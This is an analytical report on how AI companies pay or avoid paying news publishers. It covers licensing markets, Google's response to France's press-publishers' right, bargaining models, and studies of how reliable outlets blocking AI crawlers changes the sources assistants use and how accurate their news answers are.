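Pachal cites the media analyst Brian Morrissey to explain why AI companies have been slow to buy articles. Even a publisher with the world's best enchilada recipe has little to sell, because an AI needs only one recipe. Much news is similarly replaceable. An assistant can read about a central bank's decision for free in the bank's own press release. An exclusive story is worth more, but only until other outlets rewrite it, because copyright protects a reporter's wording and not the facts.

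The voluntary market fits this account fairly well. AI companies have mostly signed with publishers whose names readers recognise, such as the *Financial Times* and News Corp, which both have deals with OpenAI. These contracts commonly let the AI company draw on articles for its answers and give the publisher access to the company's technology. Amazon's deal with Reach, the publisher of the *Mirror* and the *Express*, pays according to use. By June 2026 publishers and other rights owners had also brought around a dozen claims against OpenAI and around six against Perplexity, an AI search company. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* sued OpenAI and settled by signing a commercial agreement.

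The large deals appear to be slowing. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, cites a publishing executive who said that talks with AI companies had nearly stopped, and a media consultant, Katya Gorchinskaya, who considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed. Two people's impressions are weak evidence, but the model would predict a slowdown once a company has signed a few major newspapers in each language, because another newspaper would then add little to its answers.

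AI companies can also buy the text from data brokers such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily, which crawl the web and sell what they collect. The trade is worth about $1 billion, according to an estimate that the media consultant Matthew Scott Goldstein took from a market research firm, and little of that reaches newsrooms. Exa charges $1 for every 1,000 pages of full text. At that price, the $50 million that News Corp could receive from Meta in a year would buy 50 billion pages, so Meta must be paying for more than text, probably legal safety and a reliable supply.

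The price brokers charge limits what a publisher can charge for access, unless the publisher can keep the brokers out, which is hard. People Inc., the American magazine group, sees tens of thousands of different bots a day and blocks all but 38 of them. At the *Financial Times*, one trial account tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from 700,000 internet addresses. Tobitt (2026) explains in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* that some scrapers pretend to be people or Google's crawler, which makes it harder for publishers to negotiate.

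A British bill would require bots to declare who runs them and how the content will be used. *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the heads of eight national newspapers urged the prime minister in October 2026 to support it. The bill would not require payment, but it would help publishers refuse access more effectively, so they could ask for a higher price. A payment mandate would need a similar rule, because if it charged only the company whose crawler fetched an article, an AI company could buy the text from a broker and owe nothing.

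Sellers are moving to charging by use. TollBit, a company that lets sites charge bots for each page they fetch, says more than 7,000 publisher sites have its technology. Cloudflare, which runs security services for websites, offered the same arrangement in 2025 but switched in July 2026 to paying publishers when their content contributes to an answer. Google and Microsoft are testing similar payment systems.

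The change matters because assistants retrieve far more pages than they use. The marketing firm AirOps studied more than 548,000 pages and found that about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieves appears in its final answers. At that rate, a publisher that earned 1 cent for each page fetched would need nearly 7 cents for each page used to earn the same. Pachal points out that pages ChatGPT never cites still have value because they can shape an answer. Payment by use also gives a company a reason to choose a free page over a paid one when both seem to answer the question. If free pages are less reliable on average, a badly designed payment system could lower the quality of answers even if every publisher had consented.

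Publishers would prefer a flat fee with extra payments for use. One executive told Digiday that you have to assume the upfront cheque "is the last time you'll see that money".

### Google's terms

Roxanne Carter, Google's head of public policy for copyright, told British lawmakers that the company would pay for access to material it cannot otherwise get, such as archives, data feeds and work whose owners have opted out of training. It would not pay to train on pages that anyone can read, because it regards training as statistical analysis and not copying. Digiday's *The Rundown* adds that she gave no clear answer on whether publishers could leave AI Overviews and keep the benefits of search. Google's position fits the model, because it offers money only where a publisher can withhold something.

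Google has paid for news on its own terms before. Axios' *Google will start paying publishers to license content* (2020) reported that Google announced a licensing programme that year partly to get ahead of regulators who were threatening to make it pay. The programme, Google News Showcase, has distributed at least $1 billion. Press Gazette says that publishers notionally received the money for appearing on Google News, but that many people saw it as a goodwill or lobbying measure.

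In December 2025 Google announced an AI pilot with publishers including *Der Spiegel*, *El País*, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*. It tests AI-written overviews of articles in Google News, and Google said the payments were for "extended display rights" and ways of delivering content. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026) summarises a report by The Information, based on one unnamed source, that participants must grant wide rights over their content, which could include training. Publishers that stay out will eventually lose the annual fee they now get for appearing in Google News, because Google plans to end that scheme. Google replied that it was expanding its partnerships as people's news preferences changed. It has also reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from the pilot if they opt out of AI Overviews (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty'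 if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). By October 2026 Google acknowledged that it was paying for content used to develop AI features, and it was expanding the pilot (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot*).

Suppose a publisher gets a fee of 40 from Google News. With L at 100 and M at 20, it could win another 40 for AI uses in a separate negotiation, for a total of 80. If the old fee ends for everyone and only the AI contract remains, the same bargain over AI rights gives it 40. Google would then get the additional rights for about what it used to pay without them. The reported terms come from a single source, but a company facing a payment law might offer deals early for this reason. Contracts that already combine display, retrieval and training leave less to negotiate when the law takes effect.

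### How Google responded to France's payment law

None of the largest AI developers appears to have publicly threatened to drop news from its assistant over a payment law. The closest case is France, where Google withheld an AI product for sixteen months.

In July 2019 France became the first country to adopt the EU's right for press publishers, which the French call a neighbouring right. Google first responded by announcing that it would change how news appeared in its results (Blocman, 2019, *Google has no intention of paying neighbouring rights to French press publishers*). The competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, ordered Google to negotiate and fined it €500 million in 2021 for failing to comply. Google then accepted binding commitments, which run until July 2027, to negotiate in good faith. In March 2024 the authority fined it another €250 million, partly because it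 had not told publishers it was using their content for Bard, the assistant now called Gemini (Autorité de la concurrence, 2025, English summary).

Google launched AI Overviews in nine European countries in March 2025, but not in France. A company official blamed EU technology rules for Google's slow progress in Europe and called a French launch "not impossible", Euronews (2025) reported. Those rules also applied in Germany and Spain, where the feature launched, so something specific to France must explain its exclusion. When the features reached France on 22 July 2026, the head of Google France told the news agency AFP that regulatory hurdles had kept them out, according to Shopifreaks (2026). He did not name the payment law, but it is the obvious explanation.

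Google did agree to pay something. It had written to publishers earlier that month to say that AI summaries would count towards their neighbouring-rights payments, which it already had agreements to make to 450 French news publishers. The main newspaper association, the Alliance de la presse d'information générale, complained to the authority within three weeks. The Alliance said publishers could either accept an update to their existing licence or withdraw from the features and become less visible, according to an English version of its statement, CEPIC's *Google's AI services* (2026). Google said it was surprised by the complaint and had told publishers how they would be compensated (Hirst, 2026).

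The authority's president has said that content used by AI Overviews "must be subject to remuneration" under neighbouring rights, but neither the authority nor a French court has yet ruled on that. The question is difficult because lawmakers wrote the right with extracts in mind, and an AI summary can convey a whole article without copying a sentence of it. Publishers took their case to the European Commission in October, and a French bill that would make AI companies pay for cultural content was due back in the National Assembly. La Lettre's *Google lobbies against making AI firms pay for cultural content* (2026) reported that Google had arranged to meet members of parliament in Paris later in November.

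France's experience suggests that a company facing a strict payment law and a regulator that issues fines may delay its AI features, then launch them and pay a price it has largely set itself. During the delay, French users still had ordinary search results with links to newspapers, so this kind of exclusion did far less harm than Meta's in Canada. The French case is a weaker guide to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have neither Google's history of fines in France nor a dominant search engine that would keep its users while a feature was missing.

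### Training: future use and past use

If a law charges for future training on news, a company will compare the charge with the value news adds to its next model. If news adds 20 and the charge is 30, the company can leave news out of training. Users would have trouble noticing, so excluding news from training is easier than excluding it from live answers.

A company owes a charge for past training whatever it puts into its next model, so the charge works like T. The company can escape it only by fighting it in court or by withdrawing its models from the country. Withdrawing would mean losing everything it earns there, so it should pay any moderate bill. This advantage fades if companies expect governments to impose such a charge every few years, because they would then expect to be charged later for the news they use now.

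Where no statute sets a price for news, the price depends on what each side expects from a lawsuit. Suppose a publisher has a chance q of winning D in damages, and each side would spend c on lawyers. The publisher expects to gain qD − c from a trial, and the company expects to lose qD + c. Both would prefer any settlement between those two figures to a trial, and splitting the difference equally gives qD. If D is 100, q is 20% and c is 5, they should settle for between 15 and 25. If q falls to 2%, the publisher expects to lose 3 by suing, so its threat to sue isn't credible and the company has no reason to pay.

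American judges have so far kept q fairly low for training, with important exceptions. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that AI companies' training on books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. One of them, William Alsup, held that Anthropic could train on books but could not build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The money compensated authors for how Anthropic obtained the books, so it is a poor guide to the price of a training licence. It does show that how a company obtains books can cost it more than training on them. The *New York Times* lawsuit may raise a similar issue, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,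 replied "ah nice" when a researcher described getting around the newspaper's paywall.

The other judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown that its model harmed the market for their books, but he warned that such copying would often be illegal. News publishers may be better able to show market harm, given what Turley and Nadella have said about substitution. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of Westlaw's case summaries when it trained a rival legal search tool on them. The court distinguished ROSS from generative AI, so the ruling helps publishers mainly where an AI product competes directly with the work it was trained on.

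The *Times* case was still undecided in November. The US Department of Justice has told the court that training is fair use, but it conceded that an output "reconstructing and disseminating" an original work may not be. A detailed summary of this morning's article comes closer to that description than a trained model does. Slashdot's *EU Court Advisor Warns Google AI Chatbot May Breach Copyright Rules* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court took a similar view of Gemini, concluding that it may infringe publishers' rights when it reproduces recognisable parts of their articles or gets round paywalls to answer a question. Publishers therefore seem to have a stronger legal fallback for live answers than for training, so AI companies should be more willing to pay for live answers. Pachal reaches the same conclusion by looking at buyers, who don't want to pay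 for training data that a court might soon declare free.

### A national newspaper and a local one

Suppose an AI company's assistant uses a national newspaper in 50 million answers a year and a small-town paper in 20,000, and each use makes an answer worth 2 cents more to the company. The national paper is worth $1 million a year to the company and the local paper $400. If a contract costs $10,000 to negotiate and administer, the company signs only with the national paper.

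Yet for questions about the town, the local paper may be the only source. A competitor might serve just as well for half of the answers that use the national paper, which would reduce the national paper's value to $500,000. The local paper keeps its full value per answer but is used in too few answers to make a contract worthwhile. Metering removes most of the cost of the contract, but at 1 cent an answer the local paper would earn $200 a year, which is not enough to pay a reporter.

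A standard licence is another way to reach small publishers. Google's *The Extended News Previews Program* describes one for EU countries that have adopted the press publishers' right. Eligible publications can enrol without a lawyer through Search Console, which site owners already use to manage how they appear in Google. However, Google writes the terms, and a small publisher can only accept or decline them.

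The table gives AI companies' most likely response to each kind of rule for live answers. These forecasts are inferences from the model, the French and Canadian cases and the voluntary market.

| Rule | The AI company's likely response | Large national publisher | Small local publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment law | Licenses a few well-known outlets and finds the rest elsewhere | Gets a deal, or sues to get one | Gets metered pennies or nothing |
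| Duty to bargain if it uses news, with no cap on the price | Delays features or drops the outlets it can replace | Best placed to win a deal | First to be dropped |
| Duty to pay a fixed total if it uses news | Pays, if the total is below L | Gets a share set by formula | Gets a share, often its first |
| Charge on revenue that deals reduce | Signs enough deals to clear the charge | Among the first it signs | Paid if the law rewards small deals or shares out the charge |
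| Statutory licence for retrieval | Uses news widely and pays the fee | Loses the power to refuse, and perhaps a better price | Gains income without negotiating |

The second row carries the greatest risk for local news. If an AI company drops the only newspaper in a town of 10,000 people, it loses the one source that reports on the town council, but few of its users will notice and its revenue will hardly change. A company that drops a national paper will get complaints from users who know what is missing.

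## Which sources disappear when publishers block AI crawlers

No large AI company appears to have dropped a country's news to avoid paying for it, so nobody can directly measure what its assistant would lose. The closest evidence comes from publishers that have blocked AI crawlers since 2023. Most of these publishers are reliable. How much an assistant loses is harder to estimate, because other sites may carry the same facts and some crawlers fetch the blocked pages anyway.

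### Reliable sites block more

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues took their sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent organisation that rates news outlets by hand for accuracy and political leaning. They chose 3,369 reputable sites, rated high or very high for factual reporting, and 710 misinformation sites, rated low or very low. They left out sites rated in between. They then fetched each site's robots.txt file from seven places around the world and looked for rules against 63 AI crawlers.

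In that search, 60.0% of reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, while misinformation sites averaged fewer than one. Archived copies of the files show that the share of reputable sites barring a crawler rose from 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its training crawler, GPTBot, to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Over the same period, the share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

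As a rough estimate from these counts, blocking raises the share of misinformation sites among those open to AI crawlers from 17% to 31%. Of the 3,971 sites that were online, 672 were misinformation sites. Removing the 1,908 reputable sites and 45 misinformation sites that barred a crawler leaves 2,018, of which 627 are misinformation sites. This is close to a worst case, because it treats a site that bars one crawler as closed to every AI company. It also weights all sites equally, regardless of readership.

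Popularity may explain part of the gap. More of the reputable sites are heavily visited, and popular sites are more likely to have staff who maintain their robots.txt files. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the popularity of the reputable and misinformation sites that block. The two groups looked alike among the 10,000 most visited domains but diverged below that, so the researchers concluded that popularity alone does not explain the gap. The test is weak because it covers only 45 misinformation sites and does not compare reputable and unreliable sites of the same size. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that popular websites in general block more often, with 25.2% of the thousand most visited barring GPTBot, against 10.6% of the top million. Still, 10 of the 14 most popular misinformation sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn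 and colleagues could open did not bar any AI crawlers, so popularity cannot fully explain the gap.

Some sites also refuse crawlers at the server. When the researchers visited each homepage identifying themselves as ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked them. In robots.txt, about 42% of reputable sites barred ClaudeBot, compared with 3% of misinformation sites. Counting both methods, up to 29% of the misinformation sites may be closed to ClaudeBot, so the real gap between the two groups for this crawler is smaller than the gap in robots.txt.

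Other counts also find that outlets with higher factual ratings are more likely to block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined 3,668 news outlets and found that 55.4% of those with high factual ratings barred GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those with mixed ratings and 3.7% of those with low ones. Zhu (2026), in *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*, studied 9,611 publishers and found that 47% of high-factual outlets and 8% of low-factual ones restricted at least one AI crawler. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used the same Media Bias/Fact Check ratings as Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, so any mistake in the ratings would affect both studies. The ratings also cover mostly English-language sites.

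### Training crawlers and search crawlers

Many of these refusals apply only to training. Zhu compared how each publisher treated the training and search crawlers of the same company. Among high-factual outlets, the share that restricted the training crawler was 18 percentage points higher than the share that restricted the search crawler, compared with 4 points among low-factual outlets. High-factual outlets are therefore more likely to refuse training while leaving open the crawler that might send them readers. The 60% figure therefore overstates how much an assistant cannot look up.

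Convenience also affects which crawlers publishers block. Zhu found that the difference in how publishers treat training and search crawlers shrank after July 2024, when the web services company Cloudflare introduced a tool that blocks AI crawlers in one click. Publishers that use such a tool may block search crawlers without having considered it.

The available sources also differ from one AI company to another. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, because of licensing agreements, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times*, *Bild*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI's crawlers in 2025 while blocking others.

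Some publishers now block AI bots by default. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reported that Reuters and *Time* refuse AI bots they have not approved. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reported in November that the *Journal* had done the same. With an ordinary robots.txt file, a new AI company can read a site until the publisher learns the name of its crawler, whereas with an approved list the company needs approval first. The counts above end in 2025, so they probably understate how much is closed now.

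### How to measure a pool of sources

A few sites get most of the visits, so the number of sites that block crawlers is a poor measure of what users see. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, therefore weighted sites by traffic. They followed 8,082 news and media sites from January 2022 to December 2025, using monthly estimates of each site's visits from search engines and from five AI services (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude and Grok). They also recorded whether each site's robots.txt file blocked each service. For most services, they counted only crawlers that build a search index or fetch pages for users, not training crawlers.

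Their Factual Index is a weighted average. Media Bias/Fact Check gives every site a score from 0 (very high factual reporting) to 10 (very low). If w is a site's share of the traffic and f is its score, then for three sites

Factual Index = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures concentration by adding up the squares of each site's percentage share of traffic. A higher index means less reliable sources. The index is 10,000 when one site has all the traffic and 100 when a hundred sites share it equally.

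Suppose site A is an excellent newspaper, site B is a good one, and site C often publishes false stories. The table shows what happens to the pool if A blocks the AI service.

| | Score | Share with A | Share without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 1 | 50% | – |
| Site B | 2 | 30% | 60% |
| Site C | 8 | 20% | 40% |
| Factual Index | | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Concentration index | | 3,800 | 5,200 |

With all three sites, the Factual Index is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.7, and the concentration index is 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800. When A leaves, B and C make up the whole pool and keep their 3-to-2 ratio. The Factual Index rises to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, although neither site has changed what it publishes.

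### How the pools changed

By December 2025, 2,613 of the 8,082 sites had at some point blocked ChatGPT, 2,331 had blocked Perplexity, 484 Claude and 271 Grok. Gemini had the highest count, at 2,871, but this falls to 412 if blocks of Google-Extended, which covers training as well as grounding, are excluded.

Outlets with high or very high factual ratings made up 54.5% of the sample but 85–97% of the sites that blocked each service. Newspapers made up 26% of the sample and 47–96% of the sites that blocked each service. Outlets at or slightly left of the political centre did most of the blocking, and the smallest fifth of sites did almost none.

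To measure how blocking changed each pool, Zhou and colleagues fixed every site's weight at its search traffic in 2022, before any publisher had reacted to chatbots. The index could then change only when a site left the pool. The pools available to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less factual and shifted to the political right. Claude's pool worsened slightly from April 2025, and Grok's barely changed.

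The worsening was modest because many heavily visited reliable sites still allow AI crawlers, even though reliable sites block them far more often than unreliable ones do. The monthly averages for ChatGPT's and Perplexity's pools stayed between roughly 2.5 and 2.9 on a ten-point scale, within the range that Media Bias/Fact Check calls "mostly factual", so neither can have worsened by much more than 0.4 points.

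Gemini's pool kept roughly the same factual quality even though more sites had barred it than any other AI model in the study. The researchers do not explain why. The pool's average score, weighted by traffic, stays flat when the sites that leave have about the same weighted average as the pool. Most of the sites that barred Gemini were reliable, so a few very popular sites with middling scores must also have left. For example, losing one large tabloid could offset the loss of dozens of careful regional newspapers.

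### Where the visits went instead

The pool describes the sources a service could use. Zhou and colleagues also calculated the Factual Index from the visits each service actually sent, and the results were much better. In 2025, the five services ranged from 1.68 for Perplexity to 2.18 for Grok, where lower is better, compared with 2.50 for ordinary search. Perplexity's index worsened slightly over time.

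Suppose Perplexity prefers reliable sources and sends 60% of its visitors to site A, 35% to B and 5% to C, which gives an index of 1.7. If A blocks it, Perplexity sends 95% to B and 5% to C. Its index rises by 0.6 to 2.3, while the pool's index rises by 1.7. A service that chooses its sources well can make up for much of the loss as long as another good site remains.

Zhou and colleagues measured which sites gained visits from Perplexity when similar sites blocked it. When the traffic-weighted share of sites blocking Perplexity rose by 10 percentage points among sites of the same size, the remaining sites got about 52% more visits from Perplexity. The gain was about 17% among sites with a similar factual rating and about 4% among sites with a similar political leaning. When sites were grouped by size, nearly all the gains went to the largest ones. When sites with low factual ratings blocked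 Perplexity, the remaining low-rated sites lost visits, which suggests that those readers went to better-rated sources.

The estimate for size is the least reliable. All the largest sites have almost the same value for this measure in any month, and that value rose as more of them blocked. Perplexity was also growing at the time, and if it was sending more people to large sites for some other reason, the estimate would wrongly include those visits as an effect of blocking. When the researchers reran the analysis 100 times with ratings shuffled at random among sites, the effects disappeared. This rules out a coincidence in the data, but not a general shift towards large sites.

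Traffic did become more concentrated. Perplexity's concentration index rose from about 260 when it entered the data to about 590 at the end of 2025, equivalent to a fall from 38 equally popular sources to 17. The index for ordinary search was 57, equivalent to about 175 sources. Perplexity's pool of sources became only modestly more concentrated, so most of the increase must come from which sources it selects or its users click on.

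A set of sources can also have a good Factual Index while including very little news. Newspapers received 23.6% of the visits that search engines sent to these sites, but only 6–13% of the visits from AI services. Academic journals received 1.7% from search engines and 10–16% from AI services. A medical journal scores well for accuracy but doesn't cover events such as last night's city council vote. Visits are an imperfect measure of what shapes an answer, since users may read the answer without clicking on any of its sources.

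### What blocking costs a publisher

Zhou and colleagues estimate that sites that blocked Perplexity lost 46–48% of the visits it had been sending them. They compared the change at these sites after blocking with the change at sites that had not blocked. The estimate is fairly convincing because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

Losing half the visits from an AI service may do a publisher little harm, because these services send few visitors. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026), by Meng Liu, an economist at Washington University in St. Louis, cites a study of browsing records in which 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google searches.

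A more worrying possibility for publishers is that blocking reduces their overall traffic. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, studied 30 of the largest news sites, including CNN, the BBC and the *Daily Mail*. They compared weekly visits to sites that had started blocking AI crawlers with visits to sites that had not. They used data from before May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, to exclude its effects.

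In the April 2026 version, two commercial estimates of site traffic show visits falling by about 7% within six weeks of blocking. A panel of American households whose browsing is recorded gives a similar but imprecise figure, with a range from a 14% fall to a 2% rise, so the effect on human readers might be zero. The December 2025 version reported much larger falls, of 23% in all visits and 14% in visits by people, and these figures still circulate in the trade press.

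The fall was concentrated in the 50 largest publishers, and even for them it stopped being statistically significant after about 20 weeks. For publishers ranked 101 to 500, the estimate was slightly positive but indistinguishable from zero.

The cause is also unclear. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention a blocked publisher less often, so fewer people think of visiting its site. But in September 2023 about 16% of reputable sites blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and only about 1% blocked ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for users. Blocking a training crawler does not change a model that is already trained, so it should hardly affect what ChatGPT mentions six weeks later. Zhao and Berman sensibly checked other explanations, and found that sites were no more likely to block after their traffic had fallen and that 19 of the 24 that blocked changed nothing else in robots.txt.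 Their result may still reflect something else that happened at those companies. Liu cites a study by Yu-Kai Lin in which news sites fell in the traffic rankings after blocking OpenAI's search crawler but not after blocking its training crawler, a pattern that is easier to explain.

Publishers seem to see the same difference. Liu tested whether sites that had already refused AI crawlers would use Google's opt-out from AI answers in search once it opened to everyone on 31 August 2026. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so he looked for sites that stayed in Google's ordinary results but disappeared from the sources cited in AI Overviews. One week after the opt-out opened, at least 99.5% of the 14,871 sites that had refused AI crawlers were still cited. By mid-November, the typical site that blocked Google-Extended was cited about as often as before, and Penske Media and Chegg, publishers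 that had sued Google over AI Overviews, were still cited.

For now, most reputable sources that block ChatGPT's and Perplexity's crawlers have not opted out of Google's AI answers. Liu offers several reasons, though his data cannot separate their effects. Citations bring some visits, a site that opts out on its own loses its place to a competitor, and Google reportedly pays about a hundred publishers. The opt-out was also only eleven weeks old.

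### Whether blocks keep AI systems out

Visits from Perplexity fell by half, but a perfect block should have cut them to almost nothing. Some of the remaining visits may come from pages that Perplexity collected earlier, and some from crawlers that did not obey the block.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies which found that automatic crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta respected robots.txt. In June 2024, the press reported that Perplexity's crawler had ignored it. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 26 reputable news sites that had allowed Perplexity's crawler partial access blocked it completely the month after those reports.

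The larger gap in publishers' blocks is fetching on a user's behalf. OpenAI removed its commitment to follow robots.txt for ChatGPT-User in December 2025, according to PPC Land, and Perplexity takes the same position on its own user fetcher. Southern reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, that ChatGPT was reaching sites that had disallowed it.

TollBit reported that 3.3% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in late 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that TollBit's figure for the last quarter of 2025 was 30%. TollBit earns money when publishers charge bots for access, so it benefits if publishers think robots.txt is useless. The rise could also have happened without bots becoming less compliant. When more sites add rules, the same requests start to count as violations, and fetches made at a user's request,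 which some companies say the rules do not cover, have grown. By these figures, many pages still reach AI systems against the publisher's stated wishes.

An AI system can also read a blocked article if another site carries it. Many newspapers publish the same news agency story on their sites, and the system needs access to only one copy. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, supplied AI developers with millions of paywalled articles, according to a November 2025 investigation described by PPC Land. An assistant may also use the headline and snippet in a search engine's results without opening the page.

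The most quoted evidence that blocks fail is weak. *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often*, from BuzzStream, which sells software for getting brands into the media, reported in March 2026 that 70.6% of leading news sites that blocked ChatGPT-User still appeared in AI citations. But those citations came from Google's AI products as well as ChatGPT, and blocking ChatGPT does not remove a site from Google. A site could therefore count as still cited even if ChatGPT never cited it.

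BuzzStream's text defines 70.6% as the share of blocking sites that AI systems cited, but its table defines it as the share of cited sites that block. The three figures for OpenAI's crawlers, 70.6%, 82.4% and 88.2%, equal 12, 14 and 15 out of 17, which fits the table's definition with a sample of only 17 cited sites. If the table is right, the study does not show how many blocked sites disappeared. BuzzStream also advertises 4 million citations, but its claim that about 70% of ChatGPT's citations came from sites that block ChatGPT's retrieval crawlers rests on roughly 5,600. It found that CNBC, which blocks all three of OpenAI's crawlers, appeared 1,298 times. Blocked sites can therefore remain in AI answers, but this does not show how often they do.

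Blocks work best when the AI company enforces them itself. Zyppy, a firm that advises websites on search, used Google's opt-out on its own site in September 2026 and reported that its appearances in Google's AI features fell by more than 99% within an hour.

### Blocking compared with exclusion under a payment law

Reliable outlets leave first when publishers voluntarily block AI crawlers. They would also leave first if a company dropped news to avoid a payment law, but for a different reason. The company would drop the outlets eligible for payment, and a newspaper with reporters is more likely to qualify than a site that invents stories. Mixed-quality sites that do not qualify would remain available as sources, as would foreign sites.

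An AI company that excluded an outlet to avoid paying for its news would probably remove it more thoroughly than a publisher's own block does. The company could remove the outlet as effectively as Google removed Zyppy, and might also drop sites that copy the outlet's stories. An excluded publisher would therefore probably see a larger fall in visits than the 46–48% fall in visits from Perplexity.

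Publishers have blocked crawlers one at a time, so Perplexity could send its users to another large, reliable site. If a company dropped all of a country's eligible outlets on the same day, no similar domestic site would be left. In the three-site example, A and B would both disappear, leaving the assistant with only C or no source. Foreign newspapers might replace some national stories, but they would rarely cover a local hospital or a state election.

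The blocking studies could overstate the loss in one respect, because their pools lost major publishers from several countries, while a national law would remove publishers from only one. Losing the Australian press, for example, might hardly change an assistant's answers on world affairs.

The studies are least useful for local news. The smallest fifth of sites accounted for at most 8% of those that blocked any service, so there is little evidence of what happens when they are lost. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the largest fifth of sites received about 95% of the traffic, so every small-town newspaper in the sample could disappear without noticeably changing the Factual Index.

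## What happens to AI answers when credible news cannot be retrieved

An assistant that cannot read a newspaper's report may find the same fact on another site, in which case the user loses little. It may instead find a related page with a different figure or a false story, answer from its training, or tell the user that it found nothing reliable. Researchers have measured what happens when one large outlet is missing and when an assistant cannot search at all. Nobody appears to have tested a current assistant after removing all of a country's credible outlets, which an AI company might do to avoid a payment law. The effect would probably fall between those measured in the other two cases.

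### When one outlet is missing

The BBC has tried to block AI companies from its articles, and some assistants now answer without it. *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, describes a test of four AI tools on 100 news queries. ChatGPT and Gemini never used the BBC as a source, but Perplexity used it in 36% of its answers and Google's AI Overviews in 52.5%. ChatGPT's main source was the *Guardian*, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI and appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. The *Telegraph* appeared in 4%, the *Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none.

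Gemini and AI Overviews both come from Google, so the difference between them probably reflects permission rather than how easily Google can find the BBC. A site that blocks Google-Extended in robots.txt drops out of the Gemini app but stays in AI Overviews. The test was small, with Google producing an AI Overview for only 61 of the queries, so the 52.5% figure represents 32 answers. IPPR, which wants the government to make AI companies pay for news, reported in its release which sources the tools used, but not whether their answers were right.

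Suzgun and colleagues drew all their questions from BBC reports, but a model could get the facts from any source and still be marked correct.

| Model | Answers citing the BBC | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 28.5% | 95.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 69.0% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered nine out of ten questions correctly without ever citing the BBC, so other sites must have carried most of the same facts within a day. Suzgun and colleagues write that all three models that avoided the BBC scored above 84%, but their own results show 69.0% for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. The two Gemini models scored 95.6% and 93.7%, but the researchers could not trace their sources in the same way because Gemini's links hide the address of the page they lead to.

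Grok and Claude differ in many ways besides access to the BBC, so the gap between their scores does not measure the effect of losing the BBC. The breakdown by language is more suggestive. Claude scored about one point below Grok on the English questions, but five to seven points below on the French, Arabic and Russian questions. This would be expected if a missing BBC story is easier to replace in English than in other languages, though Claude's search may simply be weaker outside English.

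### When an assistant cannot search at all

Without web search, the models Suzgun and colleagues tested scored 51–61% on the US and Canada questions, 31 to 46 points lower than with it. GPT-5's score fell the least and Grok 4's the most. Grok 4's errors rose from fewer than one to about 12 of its 25 daily questions.

Even 51% flatters the models, because they could guess among five options. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its score is

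k + (1 − k) / 5

A score of 51% then means that the model answered 39% of the questions correctly without guessing, and a score of 61% means 51%. The models could also rule out unlikely options, so the true figures may be lower.

With search switched on, average accuracy on one day's questions in April 2026 fell from 86.9% with five answer options to 70–71% without them, as graded by three AI models. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell the most, by 22 points, but the ranking of the models did not change. People do not give an assistant answer options, so 70% is closer to what they would experience. Without search or options, most answers about the day's news would probably be wrong.

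### When a country's newspapers are missing

If an AI company dropped a country's newspapers but kept everything else, its accuracy would depend on how many facts the remaining sites also carried. Let s be the share of questions that a remaining page can answer, A the accuracy when the assistant finds such a page, and B the accuracy when it does not. Then

accuracy = s × A + (1 − s) × B

The best models scored roughly 95% with search and 55% without it. These scores can serve as estimates of accuracy on questions that the remaining sources do and do not cover. If foreign newspapers and news agencies still covered 90% of what people asked about a national election, accuracy would be 91%, a loss that few users would notice. If the remaining sites covered only 10% of what people asked about a local hospital, accuracy would be 59%.

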